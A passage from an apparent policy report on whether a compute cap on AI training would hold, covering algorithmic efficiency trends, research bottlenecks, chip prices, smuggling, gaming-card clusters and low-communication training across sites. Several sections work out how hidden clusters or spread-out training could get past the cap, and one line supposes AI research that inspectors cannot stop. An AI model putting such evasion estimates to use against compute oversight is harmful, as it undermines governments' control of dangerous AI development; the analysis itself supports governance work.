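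Some of the winning tricks probably work only for this small model. For 2019 to 2023, the competition implies a 6.8-fold gain, but the experiments on the origin of algorithmic progress predict only a 2.85-fold gain. Gundlach thinks those experiments may also have missed some inventions. He notes that progress in the competition has recently sped up and thinks efficiency could improve by several more orders of magnitude before it levels off.

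In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Improving both the recipe and the data cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, compared with 1.51 for improving only the data and 1.24 for improving only the recipe.

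Gundlach's 1.6 excludes gains from better data, so it should be compared with Patel and Han's 1.24 rather than the 1.57. Patel and Han expect their experiments to understate total progress, because they used small models and left out synthetic data. They also chose one representative recipe for each year, which was not necessarily the best available. Better data may help large models less than small ones, because a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre data too.

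### Byrnes's critique of the usual figures

Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that three estimates apparently agree on three- or fourfold yearly gains only by coincidence. They are the 8-month halving time, the threefold yearly gain from prices, and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Byrnes attributes the first mostly to the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs as training runs got larger. He thinks the second mainly reflects distillation, as companies turn ever better large models into small, cheap ones.

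Amodei's figure may count some improvements twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra communication between them cuts the share of their speed that it can use from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then bring the share back to 60%, the company may count this as a 1.5-fold gain from software. An outsider who had already assumed 60% for the new chips would see no gain beyond the hardware.

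Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have cut training compute by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts better data and post-training separately and regards both as important. As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall could combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering that gets more out of the same chips, and 8 from better data. Only the learning algorithms and data reduce the number of FLOP needed, and together they would do so by a factor of 40, or 1.7 times a year.

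The breakdown is a guess that happens to fit the total. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, whereas Amodei can see methods that Anthropic doesn't publish. Still, Byrnes is right that similar estimates of different quantities don't confirm one another. The experiments at fixed compute also support his view that the underlying algorithms have improved slowly.

| Source | What it measures | Fall per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
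|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | Matching existing models' benchmark scores | 16 to 60 times | 7 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | Judgement covering all training | 10 times | 1 year |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores of the most capable models | 6 times | 1.3 years |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Inference, from prices | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
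| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Known inventions, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1 times | 3.1 years |
| Gundlach | Small model, fixed size and data | 1.6 times | 4.8 years |
| Patel and Han | Small runs, with better data | 1.57 times | 5.1 years |
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithm since 2018, without the transformer | Under 1.3 times | Over 8 years |

### The rate that applies under a low cap

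The catch-up estimates apply to someone copying an ability that existing models already have. A reasonable guess is that the computation needed for this falls by a factor of 10 to 20 each year. The copier can learn from a stronger model's output and knows in advance that the goal is achievable. These estimates matter for abilities such as helping to make weapons, if a model above the cap had them before the ban began.

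Developers cannot distil superintelligence as they can existing capabilities, because no model has reached it. The catch-up rates of 16 to 60 times a year therefore probably overstate how quickly a low cap would become ineffective against it. Even the threefold rate in the MIRI draft may be too high, since much of the historical gain came from a single invention whose benefits grew as developers used more computation, and a fixed cap would stop that growth.

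Planning on 1.6 times a year would be a mistake, however, because the experiments behind that number used no more than about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that the cap allows and left out post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models improved results on some tests as much as about ten times more training compute would have, though they needed more computation during inference. Epoch AI also compares two models trained at a scale much closer to the cap. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, and GPT-3, from 2020, each took around 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on a broad knowledge test. That implies progress of 2 to 5 times a year, although some of it may have come from gpt-oss-20b learning from stronger models.

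The bias towards large scale could also weaken. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a lasting limit on compute, researchers might develop algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs. In recent years, the companies with the most chips had little reason to look for such algorithms.

Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a fair central estimate is that better algorithms cut the computation needed for new capabilities by a factor of 2 to 3 a year, before allowing for any slowdown that the ban itself causes. A cautious planner should also consider a factor of 10. A steady rate leaves out sudden jumps. The transformer alone cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 352 at 2023's scale, or two and a half orders of magnitude. Another invention of that size could use up a margin of two orders of magnitude at once, even if average progress had been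 slow until then.

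## Judging how far a ban would slow algorithmic progress

The estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of 2 to 3 each year comes from a field whose resources are growing fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies two- to threefold. Most research computation goes into experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computation for final training runs. Researchers also build on each other's publications. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 17 inventions used in DeepSeek-V3, only five of which DeepSeek developed. A ban would stop the growth in resources and probably reverse it, so algorithmic progress should slow. How much it slows depends on how far research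 relies on large experiments.

### How much computation past inventions took

Barnett's full list has 36 pretraining improvements that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, some by way of earlier models in the same families. For each one, Barnett estimated from the original paper how many FLOP the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. Nine took a negligible number of FLOP, mostly because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently and can be tested without a full training run. The experiments behind the transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A cluster at MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents could repeat them in about 42 minutes.

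Barnett then counted how many of the inventions researchers could have developed under various caps. Capping computation at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that only very tight caps would slow innovation dramatically.

MIRI's limits are looser than that. All 36 inventions fit under its training cap of 10^24 FLOP, since none took more than 3.9 × 10^23. Twenty-four took less than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a developer needs approval. These totals cover whole papers, while MIRI's thresholds apply to single training runs, so the thresholds would restrict research even less. All 36 inventions together took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which one unregistered cluster could perform in about three years.

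The limit on hardware is a bigger obstacle. Barnett could estimate the hardware for 23 of the inventions, and eight of those used more than 16 H100-equivalents. But seven of the eight are techniques for training on large numbers of chips, which are of little use to someone with a small cluster.

The research took more computation than the published experiments did, because the papers leave out most failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale. If the published experiments were only a tenth of the total, the whole list would take one cluster 30 years, or ten clusters three years. The list also covers only pretraining and open models. On the other hand, the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to use less computation. Among inventions that took a measurable amount of computation, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical invention in 2028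 would take 10^24 FLOP, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow progress. But the trend reflects how much computation researchers chose to use, and they might manage with far less.

### Inventions that work only at large scale

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, is more optimistic about limits on hardware. Josephson's team tested several algorithmic inventions on a small version of GPT-2. Combining three that work at any scale made training 3.5 times as efficient. The largest gains in the literature, of 10 to 50 times or more, appeared only with much more computation, and Josephson credits inventions that depend on scale in this way with perhaps 99% of all past improvement. One example is multi-query attention, which saves memory. Its inventors tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem, so its value became clear only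 as models grew.

Researchers limited to small experiments might therefore miss the best ideas. Josephson expects hardware controls to slow progress but not stop it. The team's preprint, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), notes that researchers could still find improvements that work at small scale even if the world's total computation stopped growing.

"Large scale" here is still small compared with MIRI's cap, which is 25,000 times the computation used in the transformer experiments. Josephson's example of innovation under scarcity is DeepSeek-V3, which took about a tenth as many chip-hours to train as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model but still used three times as much computation as MIRI would allow. Nobody has seen how a leading laboratory would perform under a cap that low.

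### A model in which experiments drive progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what happens when computation grows more slowly. They measure ability by time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model has two equations:

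time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of algorithms, C is training compute, and E is the computation spent on experiments. F can be any smooth function. A higher β means that new ideas become harder to find at a faster rate, and a higher λ means that extra experiments help more. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If all computation grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. When Whitfill and colleagues add a growing number of human researchers to the model, the same slowdown in computation reduces the growth rate of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

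Under OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the predicted delay is seven years.

A ban would be a much greater shock. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, which fits estimates that put their ratio close to 1, and that efficiency is tripling each year when experimental compute stops growing. Efficiency then rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. After ten years it is 12 times as high, compared with 59,000 times if it had kept tripling. If λ and β are both 0.5, the ten-year gain is about 42-fold. If they are both 1 and the ban also cuts experimental compute to a tenth, the gain is only about twofold.

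These results depend on the assumption that experiments are the only input to research. The evidence for it is weak, because computation and time horizons could both have grown steadily over the same years without one causing the other. Whitfill and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the Llama and Qwen families and found that time horizon rises fairly regularly with training compute, which supports the first equation but doesn't test the second. Their figures for OpenAI imply that, with researchers included as an input, algorithms would still improve about 1.35-fold a year if experimental compute stayed fixed while staff grew 1.6-fold a year.

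### Whether research labour can replace computation

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this question with a standard formula from economics:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is the computation available for research, and L is the amount of research labour. Each equals 1 at today's level. The weight α is set at 0.5, and ρ describes how easily labour can replace computation. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour increases, so progress has a ceiling:

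highest possible pace = α^(1/ρ) × K

With ρ = −0.2 and today's amount of computation, even an unlimited number of superhuman researchers could speed up progress by a factor of at most 0.5^(−5), or 32. With ρ = −0.4, a value based on a study of American manufacturing, the limit is about 6. With ρ = 0, there is no limit.

Forethought keeps computation at today's level, but a ban would reduce it, and the ceiling falls in proportion. If research computation fell to a hundredth of today's, the formula gives these results:

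| Research labour | Pace if ρ = −0.4 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 4% of today's | 6% | 10% |
| 100 times today's | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Unlimited | 6% | 32% | No ceiling |

If ρ = −0.4, a ban could slow progress drastically regardless of any change in labour, but if ρ = 0, a hundredfold increase in labour would fully offset the cut in compute.

Nobody has measured ρ reliably for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer it from how four AI companies divided their spending between chips and staff as prices changed. Using raw computation, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (ρ = 0.6), which means labour and computation replace each other easily. The estimate fell to about zero when they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the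 size of its largest models, which means extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

They had only 27 yearly observations. They also assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI, that research computation was always a third of training computation. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much computation for experiments as for final training runs. The results could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the best way to get better evidence is to run experiments.

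Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Factory data typically cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, and they show the effect of adding workers but not of replacing them with cleverer ones. Good researchers can also design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and learn more from small ones. As algorithms improve, the same chips can run more experiments on models of a given ability.

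Sceptics argue that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter. Forethought replies that such experiments became rarer over the past decade, but progress did not slow. Josephson counters that the "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s.

A training cap would weaken the sceptics' argument, because the largest lawful model would stop growing. Large data centres could run many experiments at the full 10^24 FLOP if inspectors allowed them, whereas a secret group with 16 H100s could run only one every two years. How severe the bottleneck is therefore depends largely on how well inspectors control the large data centres.

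### AI researchers on the remaining chips

AI systems could supply the extra labour, since the MIRI draft lets large data centres go on running existing models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that still need people. However much AI labour is available, the human tasks limit the total:

maximum research effort = human effort × (1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

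Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. At the paper's value of 0.61, AI that can do half of the tasks raises research effort at most 6-fold, while AI that can do 90% of them raises it at most 366-fold. If a ban did freeze AI abilities, its effect on research would depend heavily on how much AI could already do when the ban began.

If developers can still improve their models with small training runs, each advance could speed up the next. For progress to keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips, the computation needed to run AI would have to fall quickly enough, and AI would have to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of the paper's simulations, but this is not an estimate of how likely they are to hold in reality. The simulations leave out the computation needed for experiments, which a ban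 would restrict more than any other input.

By September 2026, the feedback from better AI to faster AI research was probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that self-sustaining feedback would require each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index to raise research productivity by 15%. Staff surveys at Anthropic imply about 9%, and they probably overstate the benefit.

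METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small model quickly, and found that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. The Decoder reported that AI agents were better value than people only for budgets up to a few thousand dollars, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort in the whole competition. METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, so its results probably understate what newer agents can do. OpenAI is also rapidly increasing its use of AI for research, with the share of its research computation spent on running coding models internally rising 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

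If people still do most of the research, a reasonable guess is that a well-enforced ban would slow algorithmic progress to between a quarter and a half of its previous pace. The computation needed would then fall by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.7 a year instead of 2 to 3. If AI systems can do most of the research and inspectors can't stop them, a planner shouldn't count on any slowdown.

### Sudden gains and new methods

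Estimates of how much the transformer improved efficiency vary widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues put the gain at about 7.2-fold, or roughly two years of progress at the average rate they measured. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same study for a 60-fold gain, and their own extrapolation gives 77-fold at 2017 scale. They describe long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture.

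This pattern makes a ban less secure than the average rate of progress suggests. Suppose a dangerous system needs 10,000 times as much computation as the cap allows, and better methods halve the requirement each year. Steady progress would use up this margin in 13 years. After seven years, the remaining margin would be 78-fold, and a jump as large as the 77-fold estimate would remove almost all of it, so the ban would fail about six years early. A 7.2-fold jump would bring the failure forward by nearly three years.

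As a ban goes on, a smaller jump in algorithmic progress is enough to end it, and there is more time for one to occur. If the chance of a large enough jump were 2% a year, the ban would have about a 33% chance of failing this way within 20 years. At 5% a year, the chance would be 64%. Nobody knows the real yearly figure, because the transformer is only one example, which is too little evidence to estimate how often such inventions occur.

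Limits on computation may also be less effective at preventing jumps than at slowing routine progress. The transformer experiments would not have broken any of MIRI's limits. A ban might still make jumps rarer by reducing the number of people looking for them.

Current AI is based on deep learning, the training of many-layered networks. A method outside deep learning could produce an even larger jump. The measured rates cover only progress within deep learning, so they can't be used to estimate how likely such a jump is. A new method might also run well on ordinary processors, in which case counting AI chips would miss much of the relevant hardware.

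Governments can lower the cap as algorithms gradually improve, but they can respond to a sudden jump only if they know about it. A group working in secret could hide its discovery. Other important inventions might go unnoticed because they look useless in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that perform worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Researchers could not lawfully test such an algorithm above the cap, so the first people to discover its value might be those who break the ban.

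## Tracking how chips get cheaper and more common

Cheaper chips let more people afford the computation a dangerous system still needs, however much that is. Hardware has improved more slowly than algorithms, but restricting AI research would do less to slow hardware progress, because chipmakers have plenty of other customers.

### How fast prices fall

Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, according to Epoch AI. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%. An earlier estimate, current at the start of 2026, was 37%. For the newer figure, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them:

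performance per dollar = Σ (performance of each chip type × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

The calculation covers 24 types of chip and adjusts prices for inflation. It measures performance as a chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers scores the same as before. Developers gained a lot of speed over the past decade by moving from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones, but Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds little room left for further gains of this kind. The 49% trend doesn't depend on such gains, so it could continue without them. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses peak speed with 32-bit numbers instead, which understates what an AI developer gets for the money.

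Suppose a chip costs $30,000. The time until the same speed costs $1,000, a thirtieth as much, is:

years = ln(30) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

| Assumed trend | Growth per year | Years until $30,000 of speed costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top of Epoch AI's range | 66% | 6.7 |
| Epoch AI's current estimate | 49% | 8.5 |
| Estimate from early 2026 | 37% | 11 |
| Doubling every 2.5 years, as since the early 2010s | 32% | 12 |
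| The slow period from 2023 to mid-2024 | 6% | 58 |

The last row shows how uneven the trend is. Performance per dollar hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Three years of data with one big change of generation is a weak basis for a ten-year forecast, so a planner might assume that performance per dollar grows 30% to 50% a year. At 49%, matching the performance of the $500,000 cluster of 16 H100s would cost about $68,000 after five years.

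These are prices for a given speed. Individual chips have become more expensive, with the price of Nvidia's flagship rising from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022. The H100's price fell only from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Data-centre chips aren't sold in fractions, so someone with $1,000 would have to rent computing time or use consumer hardware.

Prices could also fall without any new technology. Google's TPU v6e chip delivers nearly six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, partly because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its suppliers, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit margin. If a ban ended the race to build data centres, Nvidia might have to sell its chips for much closer to what they cost to make.

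### How many chips exist

The world's stock of AI chips passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reported around 20 million by May. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would reach roughly 35 to 50 million by December 2026, depending on whether the 20 million describes May or the end of 2025.

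Capacity once more than tripled each year, but growth has slowed. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

These totals are estimates, and most of the underlying figures could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only dedicated AI chips from the five largest designers, so it leaves out gaming cards. It still includes chips that owners have retired, but those make little difference because most of the stock is new.

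Much of this hardware would be easy for inspectors to locate. Five American companies owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and the largest site holds 1.5 million H100-equivalents. But more than 60 giant sites, including some still under construction, together account for only roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

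If a government monitored 99% of a stock of AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s, the missing 1% would be 400,000 H100-equivalents. Violators who connected a hundredth of those would have 4,000, which could reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. The length of a secret training run depends on how many chips the violators have, regardless of how many others are in registered buildings. If the stock then quadrupled while inspectors halved the missing share to 0.5%, the number of missing chips would still double to 800,000 H100-equivalents.

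Smuggling shows that leaks on this scale are realistic. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 is under 5% of the world's stock at the time but about a third of China's. That many would be enough for 41,000 clusters at MIRI's limit.

### Gaming cards and personal computers

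Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, the top gaming card of its 2025 generation, compares with the H100 as follows on the manufacturer's specifications:

| | H100 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in 16-bit training arithmetic | 990 trillion FLOP/s | 210 trillion FLOP/s |
| Memory | 80 GB | 32 GB |
| Speed of access to memory | 3,350 GB/s | 1,790 GB/s |
| Fastest link to another chip, both directions | 900 GB/s | 128 GB/s |
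| Maximum power | 700 W | 575 W |
| Price | About $26,000 in 2025 | $2,000 at launch |

The gaming card has about a fifth of an H100's speed for less than a tenth of the price. Seventy-five of them would stay just under 16 H100-equivalents and would have cost $150,000 at the launch price, a little over a third of what 16 H100s cost in 2025. They would draw about 43 kilowatts, roughly four times as much power as the H100s.

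Ordinary computers are far slower than an H100. Microsoft requires laptops sold under its Copilot+ label to have an AI processor that performs at least 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is 2% of an H100's speed. Matching 16 H100s would take about 800 such laptops. Some desktop computers, such as Apple's Mac Studio, have a lot of memory (up to 512 GB in 2025) but only a few per cent of an H100's speed.

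Speed is the main obstacle to training on one card. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half its theoretical speed, an RTX 5090 would need about a year and a half to perform 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval, and 150 years to reach the draft's cap.

Memory is an obstacle too. A common training method needs about 16 bytes for each parameter, to store the weight, the latest correction to it, and running averages that keep the updates stable. At that rate, a 32 GB card has room for a model of 2 billion parameters. By the usual rule of 20 tokens of text per parameter, a run of 10^22 FLOP calls for a model of about 9 billion parameters, which would need the memory of at least 5 cards. A run of 10^24 FLOP calls for about 90 billion parameters, which would need at least 46 cards.

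Once a developer combines cards, the links between them matter most. In the simplest method, each card works on different text, and the cards then combine their corrections to the weights. For the model with 9 billion parameters, one full set of 16-bit corrections is 18 GB. An H100's link can send that in 0.04 seconds, and the slot that connects a gaming card to its computer can send it in 0.3 seconds. But 75 cards need ten or more computers, and an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second home network would take nearly two and a half minutes to send the corrections between them. The cards would need only about 14 seconds to calculate the corrections for a typical batch of 4 million pieces of text, so they would sit idle most of the time.

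Faster network equipment largely solves this problem. At 25 gigabits per second, the transfer takes six seconds. Slow connections therefore help a ban hold against people who casually pool their home computers, but not against a group that can spend $150,000 on cards and a little more on a network. Epoch AI notes that computing speed usually limits training more than memory access does, so total computing speed is a fair measure of a well-connected cluster, even one made of gaming cards.

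Gaming cards have recently improved more slowly than data-centre chips. The RTX 4090, launched in 2022 for $1,600, reached 165 trillion FLOP/s in the same arithmetic. Its successor is 27% faster but cost 25% more, so a dollar bought almost no extra speed after more than two years. If consumer cards instead followed the data-centre trend of 49% a year, $2,000 would buy the speed of 16 H100s after about 11 years, and well-equipped gamers would own hardware at the limit. If speed per dollar doubled every two and a half years, this would take nearly 16 years.

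### Running a model on a consumer card

Consumer hardware is much closer to the frontier for running models than for training them. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), Epoch AI found that open-weight models that fit on a single top gaming card took 6 to 12 months to match the benchmark scores of the best models overall. Epoch AI cautioned that developers tune small models for benchmarks more often than large ones, so the delay in real work may be somewhat longer.

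Running a model takes less memory than training it because it doesn't require storing corrections and averages, and because the weights can be much less precise. At 4 bits each, the weights of a model with 40 billion parameters take up 20 GB, which leaves room on a 32 GB card for the working data. Training the same model by the common method would take 640 GB.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs in 16 GB of memory, so many home computers can use it, but training it took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take 45 years on an RTX 5090. People can run the equivalent of last year's best model at home because a company with a data centre trained a small model and published the weights. Epoch AI's result therefore doesn't mean that anyone can build such a model at home.

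Hardware's ability to run models is also improving faster than its raw speed. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Running a model depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, and chipmakers have improved both.

### Physical limits on efficiency

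The energy chips use per operation can't keep falling forever. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that chips made with standard transistor technology could become about 200 times as efficient as they were in 2023. After that, the energy lost to switching transistors, charging wires and leaking current would prevent further gains.

Epoch AI gives two somewhat different rates for recent progress, 40% a year and a doubling every 2.7 years (about 29% a year). At those rates, chips would reach the limit between about 2039 and 2044. That could help a ban in its second decade, but chip progress would already have weakened the ban a lot by then. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts. If the H100 is typical of the chips that the 2023 estimate started from, hardware at the limit would match the speed of those sixteen on under 60 watts,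 and nobody could find it from its electricity use.

The limit applies to energy, so chips could still get cheaper to manufacture after reaching it. Electricity would then make up most of the cost of computing. An H100 with its cooling and other equipment uses about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs roughly $1,200 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is small compared with the chip's $26,000 price, but once hardware of the same speed costs $1,000, a year of electricity would cost more than the hardware.

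### The memory shortage

Memory has been a more immediate constraint. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Epoch AI found that AI chip production in 2025 depended on the supply of this memory and of advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor. Factories could make enough processors.

The companies that make high-bandwidth memory also make memory for phones, cars and games consoles. According to Epoch AI, demand for AI chips drove up prices across all these industries in 2025. That December, an executive at the memory maker Micron called the gap between demand and supply the most significant they had seen in 25 years in the industry.

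The memory shortage slows the spread of powerful home computers, but policymakers can't rely on it to support a ban, because a ban would probably end the AI data centre building boom that is causing it. Memory makers would then have spare capacity and an incentive to sell it to makers of phones, PCs and gaming cards. This could make consumer hardware cheaper for several years.

### Stopping chip production

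Governments could intervene at the factories instead of waiting for a limit, because very few companies make advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC, whose factories are mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designs them. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. The main exception is Huawei, whose AI chips come through a separate Chinese supply chain and made up roughly 6% of those sold in 2025. A complete halt would therefore need China's agreement as well as that of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

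The effect on ordinary electronics would depend on which components governments stopped companies from making. Stopping only high-bandwidth memory and the packaging for AI chips would end the supply of new data-centre chips with little harm to consumers, and it might relieve the memory shortage. But gaming cards use ordinary graphics memory and simpler packaging, so they would stay on sale and keep improving.

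Closing the most advanced processor factories would also stop production of the gaming cards. TSMC makes smartphone processors too, so phone and computer makers would have to return to older, slower designs. The factories that make those could not quickly meet the demand. Most chips in cars and household appliances come from older production lines, which could stay open. A halt that included ordinary memory would affect almost every electronic product. Prices of phones, cars and consoles rose in 2025 when AI used only part of the memory supply.

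A freeze would be less disruptive. Factories could keep making existing designs, but nobody could introduce a faster generation. Phones would stay available and performance per dollar would rise much more slowly, though the number of chips would still grow. The MIRI draft leaves the factories open and has inspectors track every new AI chip until it reaches a registered facility. This controls where new AI chips go but doesn't limit improvements to hardware too weak to count as an AI chip.

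Even a complete halt to chip production would leave the existing stock. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents would still be 14 million after ten years. Chips hidden before the halt would wear out at a similar rate, and a violator would find them hard to replace. A hidden cluster that could initially reach the cap in three days would take a little over eight days after ten years. Over the same period, better algorithms would probably reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a much larger factor.

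## Allowing for training spread over many sites

Hidden chips are more useful to a violator if they can work together from separate buildings. Since 2023, researchers have made this much easier with methods that let distant sites train one model over ordinary internet links.

### Why large runs usually sit in one building

In standard training, the groups of chips sharing a run combine their corrections to the weights after every batch of text, and no group can start the next batch until this exchange finishes. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips update each other several times a second, which requires the very fast links found inside a data centre.

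Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long training would take if developers used the standard method over home internet connections, which upload about 60 megabits per second. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, one exchange would take about eight days. DeepSeek-V3's training run included about 235,000 exchanges, so at that rate it would take around 5,000 years.

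AI companies have their own reasons to spread training over many sites. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could divide a 10-gigawatt run among a dozen sites, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. These linked data centres do little to weaken a ban, because each site is still enormous and easy to find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes them from community projects that train models over the internet. A secret group with many small sites could use those projects' methods.

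### How sites can train with little communication

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual procedure for adjusting a model's weights in small steps. In local SGD, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites reduce traffic by averaging their copies only occasionally. In *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, Stich (2018) proved that for convex problems, a mathematically simple class, this can work as well as constant communication. It can reduce the number of exchanges by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps, so up to a hundredfold over 10,000 steps. Training a language model is not a convex problem, so researchers had to test the idea by experiment.

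Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted it to language models in *DiLoCo* (2023), short for "distributed low-communication" training. All sites start with the same weights and train separately for a set number of steps. They then calculate:

average change = (change at site 1 + … + change at site M) ÷ M

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 at two sites. After 100 steps it is 0.56 at the first site and 0.52 at the second. The average change is 0.04, so with plain averaging both sites would continue from 0.54. DiLoCo also adds a fraction of earlier changes, which greatly improves the resulting model.

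If a model has 1 billion parameters and each change is stored as a 16-bit number, a site sends 2 GB each time it shares its changes. Over 10,000 steps, that adds up to 20,000 GB if the site sends them after every step, or 200 GB if it sends them every 100 steps. Rounding each number to 4 bits would cut the 200 GB to 50 GB, which is 400 times less than sending 16-bit changes after every step.

The loss of quality from spreading training over many sites can be small. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) describes a test in which eight groups of chips trained a model of 150 million parameters, exchanging updates to the model every 500 steps. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.73, compared with 13.68 for standard training with 500 times as much communication.

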